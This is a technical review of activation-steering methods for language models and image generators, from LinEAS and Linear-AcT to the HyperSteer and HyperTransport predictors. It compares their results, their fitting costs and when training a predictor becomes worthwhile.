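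The last row comes from reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program was the same classifier that later counted the toxic answers, which gave this method an advantage. LinEAS still matched or slightly beat it on the ordinary prompts for the two small models. But on the harder prompts, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models gave fewer than half as many toxic answers as the steered ones. Fine-tuning took 5,940 seconds, about ten times as long as LinEAS.

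The small number of examples hurt ReFT, the family of trained interventions that includes LoReFT. On DeepSeek, ReFT reduced toxicity as much as LinEAS did but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 48% to 36%. LinEAS lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model.

LinEAS maps also combine better than Linear-AcT maps. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied two LinEAS maps one after the other, such as those for "night" and "elephant", both concepts appeared in only 19% of Gemma's sentences. The rate was 1.3% with Linear-AcT and 17% with a prompt that named both concepts.

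### Results on images

Rodríguez and colleagues tested Linear-AcT on two four-step generators, FLUX.1-schnell and a fast version of SDXL. They took 2,048 image captions, added words for one of six styles, such as watercolour or cyberpunk, and fitted maps from the original captions to the styled ones. They scored the results with CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors. At λ = 1, the share of SDXL pictures that CLIP classified as having the style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption.

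Inference-time intervention also produced the styles, but it tended to exaggerate them and distort the content. It worked best at a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, whereas Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of 1 on both.

They also tested concept removal. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one. Transport maps from captions with the elephant to captions without it made the elephant fade as λ increased. Inference-time intervention removed unwanted objects only at strengths that made the rest of the picture lose its meaning.

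The LinEAS paper compared LinEAS and Linear-AcT maps on DMD2, a one-step generator, using 32 prompts from each set. CLIP similarity to the style was 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Linear-AcT. Ten participants also judged 100 combinations of prompt and style, choosing between LinEAS, Linear-AcT and inference-time intervention. They chose LinEAS 63.3% of the time, where random choice would give 33.3%. A small difference in CLIP similarity can evidently accompany a much larger difference in how people judge the images.

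These style results compare steering methods with each other, so they provide little evidence on whether steering beats a prompt that names the style. Later work on HyperTransport, a network that predicts such maps, compares steering with prompting.

### Changing only part of a picture

Both methods learn a single linear function for each activation from values averaged over the whole image, then apply it at every image position and denoising step. This suits changes that should apply everywhere, such as a style or colour palette, and it can even remove a large object such as an elephant. But the user cannot turn one dress red without affecting the wall behind it.

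Treating each denoising step separately seems to matter less than one might expect. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers FLUX.1, whose early layers keep text and image tokens in separate streams that exchange information. It adds a different vector at each text position in the text stream. It computes these vectors from pairs of prompts with and without the concept, and scales them by how relevant the concept is to the current prompt. In its general form, the method uses separate vectors for every denoising step.

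Those extra vectors turned out to be unnecessary. In a test on four-step FLUX.1-schnell, the goal was to stop the model from drawing the cartoon dog Snoopy, so lower CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" is better:

| Steering | Similarity to "Snoopy" |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| Separate vectors for each of the four steps | 18.7 |
| Vectors from the first step, used at all four | 18.7 |
| First two steps only | 18.8 |
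| Last two steps only | 26.5 |

Even the last row overstates the effect of late steering, because SHIFT also changes a summary vector of the prompt, and this change alone gave a score of 26.5. Konovalova and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same generator in which the text stream's share of influence fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. The text stream hardly affects the picture by the time a step-specific vector could help. Steering the image stream instead might have a different effect.

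SHIFT is good at removing concepts from whole pictures. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector counted 612 instances of nudity from unmodified FLUX.1-schnell, 105 with SHIFT, and 342 with the best of five methods that edit the weights. The detector counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. On ordinary captions, image quality and similarity to the caption barely changed. SHIFT's lead was much smaller on the slower FLUX.1-dev, with 152 detections against 173 for the best alternative. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell worked almost as well on FLUX.1-dev, with 156 detections.

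Small objects such as glasses, hats and smiles were harder to remove. When Konovalova and colleagues raised the steering strength from 10 to 30, the share of pictures that still showed the object fell from 79.5% to 49.1%. The rest of the picture also changed substantially, with the change outside the object's region rising from 0.27 to 0.54 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical pictures score 0. The paper does not claim precise local editing.

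*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts steering to a region of the image. It uses sparse autoencoders, which supply many ready-made directions. To find the right one without written labels, the researchers collect the 64 image patches that activate each feature most and average their vectors from SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. For a query such as "red dress", they pick the feature whose average is most similar to the query's vector. A better version first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the query's vector, so that the search concentrates on the colour. A segmentation model then outlines the dress, and the program adds the chosen direction only to image tokens inside the outline.

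The benchmark has 1,000 such edits. It measures how much closer the target region moves to the query and how much the rest of the picture changes, as measured by LPIPS. One reference method writes the change into the prompt and generates the picture again from the same noise. The other adds the full difference in activations between the original picture and the re-prompted one, which requires generating the re-prompted picture first. The last column in each pair shows results for a single feature from the best autoencoder.

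| Generator | Gain in region (×1,000): new prompt / full difference / one feature | Change outside: new prompt / full difference / one feature |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint, one step | 37.9 / 38.8 / 33.4 | 0.39 / 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt, one step | 36.4 / 29.0 / 22.6 | 0.29 / 0.06 / 0.05 |
| SANA, many steps | 39.3 / 34.8 / 30.0 | 0.42 / 0.22 / 0.24 |

One feature produced 78% to 86% of the gain from the full difference. A new prompt made the requested change more strongly than steering did, but it also changed the rest of the picture 1.7 to 5 times as much. This is an advantage of steering over prompting for someone who already has a picture they like.

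The gains should be discounted somewhat because Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, and reported each edit at whichever strength scored best. They also didn't compare the method with dedicated image editors, the obvious alternative for this job.

An outline doesn't fully contain the effect, because the altered tokens can still influence tokens outside it through attention. Features that produce a stronger edit can also change the surroundings more. Searching for the colour instead of the whole phrase raised the average gain by 40% on SANA-Sprint, 11% on Nitro and 44% on SANA, but on SANA it also increased the change outside the region. In one example, doubling the strength had no further effect on the red dress but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

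### Following a curve between two states

Another limit is that steering a gradual change with a fixed direction assumes that the intermediate stages, such as those between straight and coily hair, lie on a line between the two extremes. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by prompting FLUX.1 for five ordered stages (straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily) from the same starting noise. It did the same for other concepts, including age, facial expression and the growth of a caterpillar into a butterfly.

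The middle stages were far from the straight line between the endpoints. Typically, more than 0.7 of the distance to a middle stage was at right angles to that line, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees or more. When steering followed the straight direction, the hair stayed straight as the strength increased and then suddenly curled.

Their method, KANSteer, learns a curve through the stages. One small network e gives each activation x a position z = e(x) along the curve. A second network γ turns any position back into a point in activation space. Steering by α moves the activation along the curve:

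x → x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

For example, if the curve were γ(z) = (z, z²), a step of 1 from z = 0 would add (1, 1), and the same step from z = 1 would add (1, 3). If the curve is straight, the formula reduces to ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

In the table, the CLIP score measures how closely the change in the picture matches the change in the words (higher is better). FID measures how far the steered pictures, as a group, are from pictures made by prompting for each stage (lower is better).

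| Generator | CLIP score: fixed direction / curve | FID: fixed direction / curve |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 / 0.170 | 47.9 / 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 / 0.149 | 38.2 / 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | 0.053 / 0.110 | 46.7 / 33.8 |

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve only once, on the one-step generator, and it also worked well on the slower ones. A curve fitted on just the first three stages of hair could produce curly and coily hair, which were outside its training data, while steering along a straight line produced visible errors.

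The curve helped most for concepts whose stages lie furthest from a straight line, such as hair and facial expression. Human age was closer to a line, and the fixed direction also reached old age, though less smoothly. On the one-step generator, the curve still left 47% of the variation in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62% for the line. The paper does not test Linear-AcT or LinEAS, so it is unclear how much the curve would improve on a good transport map. KANSteer also needs far more data than those two methods, since each concept took 800 starting points with five pictures each. For a change with no important middle stages, such as adding a watercolour look, a transport map makes more sense because it needs less data.

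### How much of fine-tuning can a vector replace?

The best evidence on this for images comes from Meral, Oktay and colleagues' *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (November 2026). They took image generators that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning and tried to reproduce each improvement by adding fixed vectors to the original model. The vectors differed between layers and between early and late denoising steps, but were the same for every prompt and every position in the picture.

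They trained the vectors to make the original model's denoising predictions match those of the fine-tuned model, without using the reward. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors had 0.29 million trained parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the fine-tuned LoRA. The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuning gain that the vectors recovered. The simpler alternative averages the changes in activations that fine-tuning caused.

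| Original model | What fine-tuning rewarded | Average change | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Predicted human preference | 61.0 | 90.8 |
| Same, free to drift further from the original | Predicted human preference | 70.8 | 95.2 |
| Same | Spelling requested text correctly | 21.5 | 94.4 |
| Same | Drawing the right objects together | 12.2 | 95.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Predicted human preference | 64.7 | 90.0 |
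| FLUX.1-dev, all weights fine-tuned | Predicted human preference | 79.0 | 96.3 |

A fixed vector can improve spelling even though every prompt asks for different words, apparently because the vector changes how the image tokens use the text, while the frozen model supplies the words. When Meral and colleagues made the image tokens take their text information from the unsteered model, only 20.5% of the vectors' gain in spelling remained. The same change left 26.4% of the fine-tuned model's gain, so fine-tuning appears to work in largely the same way. As in SHIFT, the early denoising steps mattered most.

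A LoRA with the same number of parameters as the vectors, trained to imitate the same fine-tuned models, showed no clear advantage on the image generators, even though a LoRA can respond differently to each input. Training the vectors directly with reinforcement learning, instead of copying a fine-tuned model, produced 104.6% of the fine-tuned models' gain in spelling and 103.6% of their gain in predicted preference. In a study, 25 raters liked these pictures about as much as the fine-tuned model's.

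Supervised fine-tuning still outperformed vectors at reproducing specific subjects. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on pictures of a subject so that it can draw that subject in new scenes. Vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness for six fictional people, and 73% to 95% of the improvement in similarity to the subject for four publicly available DreamBooth LoRAs. A LoRA of the same size recovered more in these tests. This fits the idea that vectors are better at bringing out what a model can already do than at adding information it lacks, such as a new face.

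In Kunda and colleagues' work on language models, steering vectors fell well short of the LoRAs they came from. Those vectors averaged the effect of the weight changes and acted at a single layer. Averaging also did poorly for images, where vectors trained on the model's output at every layer did far better. Part of the gap in language models may therefore come from how Kunda and colleagues computed the vectors.

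Copying a fine-tuned image model with vectors took up to 17 hours on a high-end graphics processor, in addition to the fine-tuning itself. The vectors also copied unwanted changes. One preference-tuned model produced pictures for the same prompt that were only about half as varied as before, and the vectors reduced variety by the same amount. Training a LoRA is still the better choice for putting a particular product or person in pictures, but vectors are a serious alternative for a general quality that the model already achieves some of the time.

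### Vectors shared between text and images

Some recent models generate both text and images one token at a time, using the same weights. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (October 2026), Zeng, Subramani and colleagues tested whether a vector computed from text also steers images, and vice versa. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of short sentences ("a person is happy", "a person is sad") and 100 pairs of edited images, and computed a difference-in-means vector from each set.

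In the 8-billion-parameter model UniAR, vectors from text had on average 84% as much effect on pictures as vectors from pictures. Vectors from pictures had 74% as much effect on text as vectors from text. In two other models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered pictures better than picture vectors did, mainly because those models' picture vectors were weak. Steering pictures with text vectors is convenient because pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect are much easier to make than such pairs of pictures.

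Vectors for concepts specific to one medium also affected the other, though more loosely. A vector for formal language made the model draw people in more formal clothes, and one for low image resolution made its text shorter and vaguer. Zeng and colleagues found that text and picture activations occupy separate regions in these models, but that the directions for many concepts are partly aligned. In UniAR's middle layers, the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the happy–sad vectors from pictures and from text had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

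Steering for size transferred well from text to pictures but poorly from pictures to text. Steering for left and right almost completely failed to transfer in either direction, with 8% of its normal effect on pictures and 1% on text.

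## Fitting each concept or predicting the intervention

For each new concept, most steering methods require someone to collect examples, fit a vector or a map, and often search for a good strength. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network or, in this case, of an intervention. Once trained, it can avoid this work by predicting an intervention from a description of the concept. Training a hypernetwork takes far more compute than fitting a single concept, so it is worthwhile only for someone who needs many. On the published figures, the break-even point is often a few hundred concepts, but it can exceed a thousand when the alternative is a fast fitting method.

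### What one concept costs

The table breaks down what one concept requires in two cases. The first is a ReFT-r1 vector for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, based on figures from Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues. The second is a LinEAS map for the one-step image generator DMD2, based on figures from *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). The storage estimates assume two bytes per number.

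| Cost | ReFT-r1 vector, Gemma-2-2B | LinEAS map, DMD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 144, for about $0.008 | 32 prompts with the concept |
| Fitting | About 666 trillion operations | 936 seconds |
| Strength search | 140 answers to generate and judge | None |
| Storage | About 5 kilobytes | At most about 1.3 megabytes |
| Extra computation when running | Under 0.001% | None once merged into the model |

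Examples cost almost nothing if a language model writes them, but more if people have to write or check them. When Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples for each of ten concepts, its scores levelled off as the number of examples grew, so a concept may not need all 144.

Fitting the vector is also quick. An A100 graphics processor can perform up to about 312 trillion operations a second, so 666 trillion should take seconds in principle. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted inference-time intervention to a language model in 4 seconds. Fitting took much longer on image generators. Across four methods, Maiorca and colleagues needed 641 to 1,290 seconds per concept on DMD2 and 138 to 543 on another one-step generator, Nitro-1-PixArt. Even difference in means, which only requires averaging, took 641 seconds on DMD2, probably because they fitted it layer by layer, with the earlier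 interventions switched on, at 256 places in DMD2 and 56 in Nitro. Recording every layer in a single run would save time, but it would not account for how each intervention changes the input to the next layer.

The strength search can cost more than the examples. AxBench tests 14 strengths on ten instructions, which makes 140 answers per concept, and each answer gets three scores. If the judge reads 500 tokens per score, it reads 210,000 tokens per concept. That costs about 3 cents at the price Wu and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini, or four times the cost of the examples. For 16,000 concepts, the search would require 2.24 million answers. A method that works at one fixed strength doesn't need this search. Maiorca and colleagues used λ = 1 throughout, and FLAS also did well on AxBench at a single setting.

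Storage is rarely a problem, even for LoRA. In the toxicity tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, the LoRA for Gemma-2-2B had about 800,000 parameters, or 1.6 megabytes. Ten thousand such LoRAs would take up 16 gigabytes, about as much as one 8-billion-parameter model.

The methods also differ little in the memory and computation they need at run time. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token context, *On representation steering* puts the memory overhead at about 0.02% for a vector, 0.39% for a rank-8 LoRA at one layer and 2.5% for a 100-token prompt. The extra computation is well under 1% in every case, even for a 400-token prompt. The computation saved by replacing a short prompt is therefore too small to justify steering. It is more useful to compare what the methods require for fitting and for finding the right strength, and how much delay these steps cause when a user is waiting.

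### A small LoRA is cheap too

Papers on steering, including one by Maiorca and colleagues, often start from the premise that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute. The 5,940 seconds that Rodríguez and colleagues spent on a LoRA are weaker support for this than they seem. The LoRA was tiny, with a rank of 2, and training took so long because they used reinforcement learning, which requires the model to keep writing new answers during training.

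Ordinary supervised training is much faster. Each step is a forward and a backward pass through the frozen model, as in training a steering vector, so the two should take about the same time with the same examples and number of steps. At the speed of Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuning run (1,000 examples in ten minutes), training a rank-2 LoRA for 30 steps of eight examples would take under three minutes.

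Such small LoRAs can work well. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), rank-1 LoRAs were about as accurate over ten tasks as rank-8 LoRAs. Meral and colleagues compared their steering vectors with a LoRA of the same size. On image generators, the LoRA did about as well as the vectors after the same number of updates. On the video generator Wan2.1, it did worse, reproducing 69.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 111.9% for the vectors.

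The evidence doesn't show that either steering or LoRA generally needs less data than the other. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared them on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. LoRA was less effective than steering at every number of training examples, and it damaged the model's other abilities more as that number grew. But this is one task on one model, and in AxBench LoRA beat ReFT-r1 on average with only 72 examples per concept.

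Fine-tuning, like activation steering, can predict an intervention instead of fitting one for each concept. Maiorca and colleagues cite Text-to-LoRA, which predicts LoRA weights from a written description, and HyperDreamBooth, which predicts a LoRA for a person or object in a picture and then refines it for about 20 seconds.

### HyperSteer: from a description to a vector

The AxBench paper already included a simple predictor. Wu and colleagues trained a ReFT-r1 vector for each of about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to read a concept's description and output its vector. On concepts left out of this training, the predicted vectors detected the concept almost as well as vectors fitted to it but steered less well, scoring 0.415 against 0.509 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.466 against 0.630 on the 9-billion one. Training the predictor also requires fitting thousands of vectors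 first.

HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues introduced in June 2025, learns directly from the steered text. It works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description s of the concept, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". It starts as a copy of Gemma with the last few layers removed, keeping 22 of 26 layers for the smaller model and 34 of 42 for the larger.
2. Gemma reads the user's request x. At each of its own layers, the hypernetwork attends to Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, so it can take the request into account.
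3. A small feed-forward network turns the hypernetwork's final vector at the last token of the description into a steering vector, Δ(s, x).
4. The program adds this vector to Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, at every token.

Training uses AxBench's example answers and the same loss as for a single trained vector, with Δ(s, x) in place of v. Only the hypernetwork's weights change. The full training set has about 16,000 descriptions with 72 requests and answers for each, or more than a million examples.

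Sun and colleagues also tested two simpler versions. One takes only the description as input, and the other takes the description and the request as a single text, without access to Gemma's activations. In the table, "seen" concepts were used in training, though the test requests were new.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, held out | 9B, seen | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
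| ReFT-r1, fitted to each concept | 0.509 | n/a | 0.630 | n/a |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and request | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with Gemma's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

The best version beats ReFT-r1 even on concepts held out of its training. It matches prompting on seen concepts but trails it by about 0.15 on held-out ones, on both models. Sun and colleagues' description of it as on par with prompting is therefore true only of seen concepts, whereas the reason for having a predictor is to handle unseen ones. PSR, a later method fitted separately to each concept, scored higher than prompting on both models. FLAS, a later predictor that also takes a written description, at least matched prompting on held-out concepts, so a predictor can close the gap if it controls a more flexible intervention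 than a single vector.

More training concepts help, but with diminishing returns. As Sun and colleagues increased the number from 10 to about 16,000, the score on held-out concepts rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase. Another tenfold increase would take 160,000 concepts, ten times as many as AxBench has. A smaller test on ten concepts suggests that the predictor's knowledge of language also matters. Starting from random weights instead of Gemma's lowered the held-out score from 0.623 to 0.582. Increasing the hypernetwork from 2 layers to 20 raised the score from 0.549 to 0.623 on held-out concepts, but only from 0.707 to 0.733 on seen ones.

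The best version uses extra compute and memory at run time, which accounts of steering usually omit. Its vector depends on the request as well as the concept, so the hypernetwork has to run again for every request. For the smaller Gemma, the hypernetwork has almost exactly as many parameters as the model it steers, so keeping both in memory roughly doubles the space needed for weights. The version that takes only the description as input avoids this by producing one reusable vector per concept, but it scores much lower.

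### HyperTransport: from a CLIP embedding to a map

HyperTransport, which Maiorca and colleagues revised in December 2026, does the same for image generators with a far smaller network. It predicts the kind of map used in Linear-AcT and LinEAS, wa + b for each activation a, with the same strength λ from 0 to 1.

For a concept such as "Van Gogh style", a language model writes 32 image prompts that show it, and the program averages their CLIP vectors. The hypernetwork combines this average with a learned code for each layer of the generator and outputs one set of slopes w and one set of intercepts b for that layer. It has 5.9 million parameters for DMD2 and 4.7 million for Nitro, about a thousandth of the size of the generator.

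During training, the program applies the predicted maps while the generator processes neutral prompts. It also runs the unmodified generator on prompts that contain the concept. As in LinEAS, it sorts the steered values s and the target values t for each activation, but it averages the gaps without squaring them:

W = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − tᵢ|

In the earlier example, the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 3, 5 and 7. If the predicted map changes nothing, the loss is (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. If the hypernetwork predicts 2a + 3, the loss is 0. Training backpropagates the loss through the frozen generator and updates the hypernetwork by gradient descent, so the hypernetwork gradually learns which map suits each CLIP vector.

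Maiorca and colleagues report that leaving the gaps unsquared works better. It strengthens the concept, but the pictures follow the original prompt less closely. On DMD2, similarity to the concept rose from 0.271 to 0.280 while similarity to the prompt fell from 0.437 to 0.416, which looks more like the effect of a stronger setting than of a better method.

The full dataset has 777 concepts, one of them a generic source of neutral prompts. The rest come from ten categories, including art techniques, historical periods, colour treatments and individual artists. Maiorca and colleagues used 618 concepts for training, including 32 set aside for tuning, and held out 158. They fitted the other steering methods separately to each held-out concept, so HyperTransport was the only steering method tested on concepts it had not been trained on.

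Two CLIP scores summarize the results. Input Fidelity measures how similar the picture is to the original prompt, and Concept Fidelity measures how similar it is to the target concept. Each cell gives Input Fidelity first.

| Method | DMD2: fidelity | DMD2: seconds per concept | Nitro: fidelity | Nitro: seconds per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.467 / 0.204 | n/a | 0.440 / 0.213 | n/a |
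| Prompting | 0.446 / 0.262 | n/a | 0.416 / 0.261 | n/a |
| Difference in means | 0.285 / 0.275 | 641 | 0.334 / 0.254 | 138 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.305 / 0.275 | 1,290 | 0.279 / 0.254 | 320 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.355 / 0.322 | 775 | 0.391 / 0.265 | 167 |
| LinEAS | 0.431 / 0.278 | 936 | 0.398 / 0.264 | 543 |
| HyperTransport | 0.416 / 0.280 | 0.26 | 0.390 / 0.266 | 0.08 |

HyperTransport matches LinEAS at expressing the target concept but follows the prompt slightly less well. Its reported speed-up of 3,600 to 7,000 times covers only the last step. Before that, a language model takes up to 2 seconds to turn the user's phrase into 32 prompts. Including that time, HyperTransport is about 400 times faster than LinEAS on DMD2 and 260 times faster on Nitro, so a user waits about 2 seconds instead of about 10 minutes.

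On Nitro, Linear-AcT performed as well as HyperTransport and LinEAS, and fitting it took less than a third of the time needed for LinEAS. Someone with a short list of concepts for a generator like this would have little reason to use a more elaborate method.

The user can also skip the language model and supply a single sentence. On DMD2, this lowered Concept Fidelity from 0.280 to 0.247, leaving a little over half of the gain over no steering. With one sentence, LinEAS reached a Concept Fidelity of 0.307, but its Input Fidelity fell to 0.328, presumably because it copied the sentence's content along with its style.

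The random split put some near-duplicate concepts, such as "dry-brush" and "dry-brush-technique", in both the training and held-out sets, which could inflate the predictor's results. Maiorca and colleagues checked this by dividing the held-out concepts into thirds by their distance from the nearest training concept. On DMD2, Concept Fidelity was 0.282 for the nearest third and 0.284 for the farthest, so near-duplicates don't explain the result. On Nitro it fell from 0.276 to 0.257, a noticeable drop given that the total gain was about 0.05. Every held-out concept belongs to one of the ten categories used in training, so the test covers new styles and settings but not new kinds of concept.

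HyperTransport also works on FLUX.2 [klein], a newer four-step generator with 4 billion parameters. With the same map applied at every step, it scored 0.267 on held-out concepts and LinEAS scored 0.269. The prediction took 36 milliseconds, while LinEAS took 688 seconds on the same type of processor.

### Steering with a reference picture

Because CLIP places pictures and text in the same space, HyperTransport can take a picture as its input. Maiorca and colleagues trained it on text alone and then gave it CLIP vectors of reference images of the concept. On DMD2, Input Fidelity was 0.418, about the same as with text. Concept Fidelity was 0.257, and the gain was about 70% of what text descriptions produce.

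The transfer works in only one direction. A hypernetwork trained on pictures and then given text steered so strongly towards the concept that the original prompt was lost, with an Input Fidelity of 0.205. CLIP's text and picture vectors share a space but are evidently not interchangeable. Using pictures for both training and input raised Concept Fidelity to 0.274, so it makes sense to include them in training if a developer expects mostly reference pictures.

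Guiding a generator with a reference picture is useful when a look is hard to put into words. Adapters such as IP-Adapter also allow this for text-to-image generators. These adapters need paired training data for each generator and add new attention layers to it, while HyperTransport adds nothing beyond the network it already uses for text. The paper doesn't compare the quality of the two methods.

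### HyperTransport against a prompt

Prompting needs no fitting and no predictor, so it is the natural alternative for concepts that arrive on demand. In the CLIP scores above, HyperTransport makes the concept somewhat stronger than prompting does on the two one-step generators, but follows the original prompt less well. CLIP scores can disagree with human judgement, so Maiorca and colleagues also had 19 people and a vision-language model, InternVL2.5-26B, evaluate the images.

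The judges first viewed each picture alone and decided whether it was faithful to the original prompt, ignoring its style. They then saw pairs of pictures, one from each method, and chose the one that showed the concept better. They could also answer "both" or "none", which count as ties in the table. The model's ties also include cases where its answer changed when the two pictures swapped places.

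| Judgement | Prompting | HyperTransport | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the prompt, people | 54.7% | 41.8% | n/a |
| Shows the concept better, people, all 285 answers | 14.0% | 33.3% | 52.6% |
| Same, only the 96 pairs with two faithful pictures | 11 votes | 30 votes | 55 votes |
| Faithful to the prompt, model | 82.9% | About 71% | n/a |
| Shows the concept better, model, pairs with two faithful pictures | 21.6% | 42.9% | 35.5% |

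The paper accurately reports that judges preferred HyperTransport about twice as often, but it is easy to read too much into this result. More than half of the human answers were ties, and the 73% preference for HyperTransport among faithful pairs comes from 41 decisive votes, 30 of them in its favour. The preference is probably real, since the larger set of 135 decisive votes gives 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 78% after allowing for differences between participants.

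However, people judged only how well each picture showed the concept. They chose HyperTransport by 22 votes to 10 even in pairs where only the prompted picture was faithful to the request. A user who asks for a watercolour of a microscope also wants to see the microscope, and prompting kept the requested content more often by 13 percentage points. Steering at a lower strength would presumably narrow this gap, but it would also lose some of HyperTransport's advantage in showing the concept. The judges compared only pictures made at full strength.

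The prompting baseline was also minimal. It added the concept's name to the end of the prompt, while HyperTransport used 32 written descriptions. Maiorca and colleagues avoided rewriting the prompts with a language model because this would delay each request. But HyperTransport calls a language model once per concept, and the same call could produce a richer style phrase to reuse in every prompt. Comparing HyperTransport with that baseline would better show whether the predictor is worth training.

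Prompting caught up with HyperTransport on FLUX.2 [klein], where their Concept Fidelity scores were nearly equal (0.271 for prompting and 0.267 for HyperTransport). Maiorca and colleagues did not run the judging on this generator, and they name continuous control of strength as HyperTransport's remaining advantage there. The result resembles the pattern in language models, where prompting improved more than other methods as models got larger. If newer image generators keep getting better at following prompts, a predictor that only switches a style on will be harder to justify.

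### The break-even point

Suppose that training a predictor costs T, each prediction costs p, and fitting one concept separately costs f. The predictor is cheaper once the number of concepts N satisfies

N > T / (f − p)

Training HyperTransport took about 64 GPU-hours, or 8 hours on eight GPUs. Maiorca and colleagues estimate that fitting LinEAS separately to all 618 training concepts takes about 170 GPU-hours, so the fitting time per concept is f = 170/618 ≈ 0.275 GPU-hours, or 16.5 minutes. The prediction time per concept, p, is a fraction of a second and barely affects the break-even point, which is 64/0.275 ≈ 233 concepts.

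It varies greatly with the alternative. The table uses the measured fitting times for the held-out concepts, so its first row differs slightly from 233. The Nitro rows assume that training the predictor also takes 64 GPU-hours.

| Alternative to the predictor | Seconds per concept | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| LinEAS on DMD2 | 936 | 246 concepts |
| Linear-AcT on DMD2 | 775 | 297 concepts |
| LinEAS on Nitro | 543 | 424 concepts |
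| Linear-AcT on Nitro | 167 | 1,380 concepts |

The last row is the fairest comparison for Nitro, because Linear-AcT worked as well as the predictor there. All four rows leave out the labour of getting a hypernetwork to train properly, and counting it would probably favour separate fitting further. They also assume that the predictor trains on all 618 concepts, however many the user needs.

For HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues measured the computation needed to match the loss of ReFT-r1 on ten of the training concepts. They repeated this with training sets of 10 to 16,000 concepts and fitted a curve to the cost per concept, in trillions of operations:

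cost(c) ≈ 88 + 1,521 · exp(−0.0034c)

c is the number of concepts in the training set. The number of operations falls below the 666 trillion needed for a separate ReFT-r1 vector at about 284 concepts, and approaches 88 trillion as c grows.

That figure applies to a list of concepts fixed in advance, because the test concepts were part of the training. HyperSteer needed the full set of 16,000 training concepts to do well on unseen ones. On the same curve, training on all 16,000 takes as much computation as fitting about 2,100 separate vectors. The final model may have taken more, because the curve counts only the computation needed to match ReFT-r1. For a small language model, one processor could fit those 2,100 vectors in a few hours. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to train HyperSteer, and a stronger one is that it needs no examples for a new concept.

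### What a predictor cannot represent

HyperTransport predicts LinEAS interventions, so it shares their limits. The maps apply to the whole picture and stay the same at every denoising step. Maiorca and colleagues have tested HyperTransport only on one-step and four-step generators. They suggest that it could predict more flexible interventions, such as ones that vary by position, but this is only a proposal so far.

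The encoder also limits the hypernetwork. If CLIP gives two concepts nearly the same vector, the hypernetwork will give them nearly the same map. This could be a problem for technical subjects such as medical scans, which CLIP may represent poorly. Concept Fidelity on held-out concepts varied with the encoder, from about 0.27 with CLIP to between 0.23 and 0.26 with encoders trained only on text. A specialized encoder might help, and it would require retraining only the hypernetwork.

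Steering towards even a suitable concept can remove content that the prompt asked for. In one example, steering towards a "cosmic aesthetic" removed the microscope. A user who fits each concept separately could notice this and adjust the map. Someone who predicts thousands of maps on demand won't look at most of them, so this approach also needs an automatic check of the output.

HyperSteer similarly depends on AxBench, whose concepts come from labels for SAE features. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts are limited in scope and difficulty, and suggest collecting others from people or other high-quality sources. A predictor trained on such labels won't necessarily do well on a subtle request, such as making a model more willing to admit uncertainty.

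Training also requires backpropagating through the steered model, which Maiorca and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for very large models such as the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image-Edit. LinEAS also requires this, but the simpler Linear-AcT and difference in means need only forward passes, so they may be the only practical methods for models of that size.

### When each route pays

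For up to a few dozen concepts known in advance, fitting each one separately is the sensible choice. It takes little compute at that scale, works at least as well as prediction, and lets the user inspect each result. On an image generator, Linear-AcT is worth trying before LinEAS. On a language model, a trained intervention such as PSR will probably beat a predicted vector.

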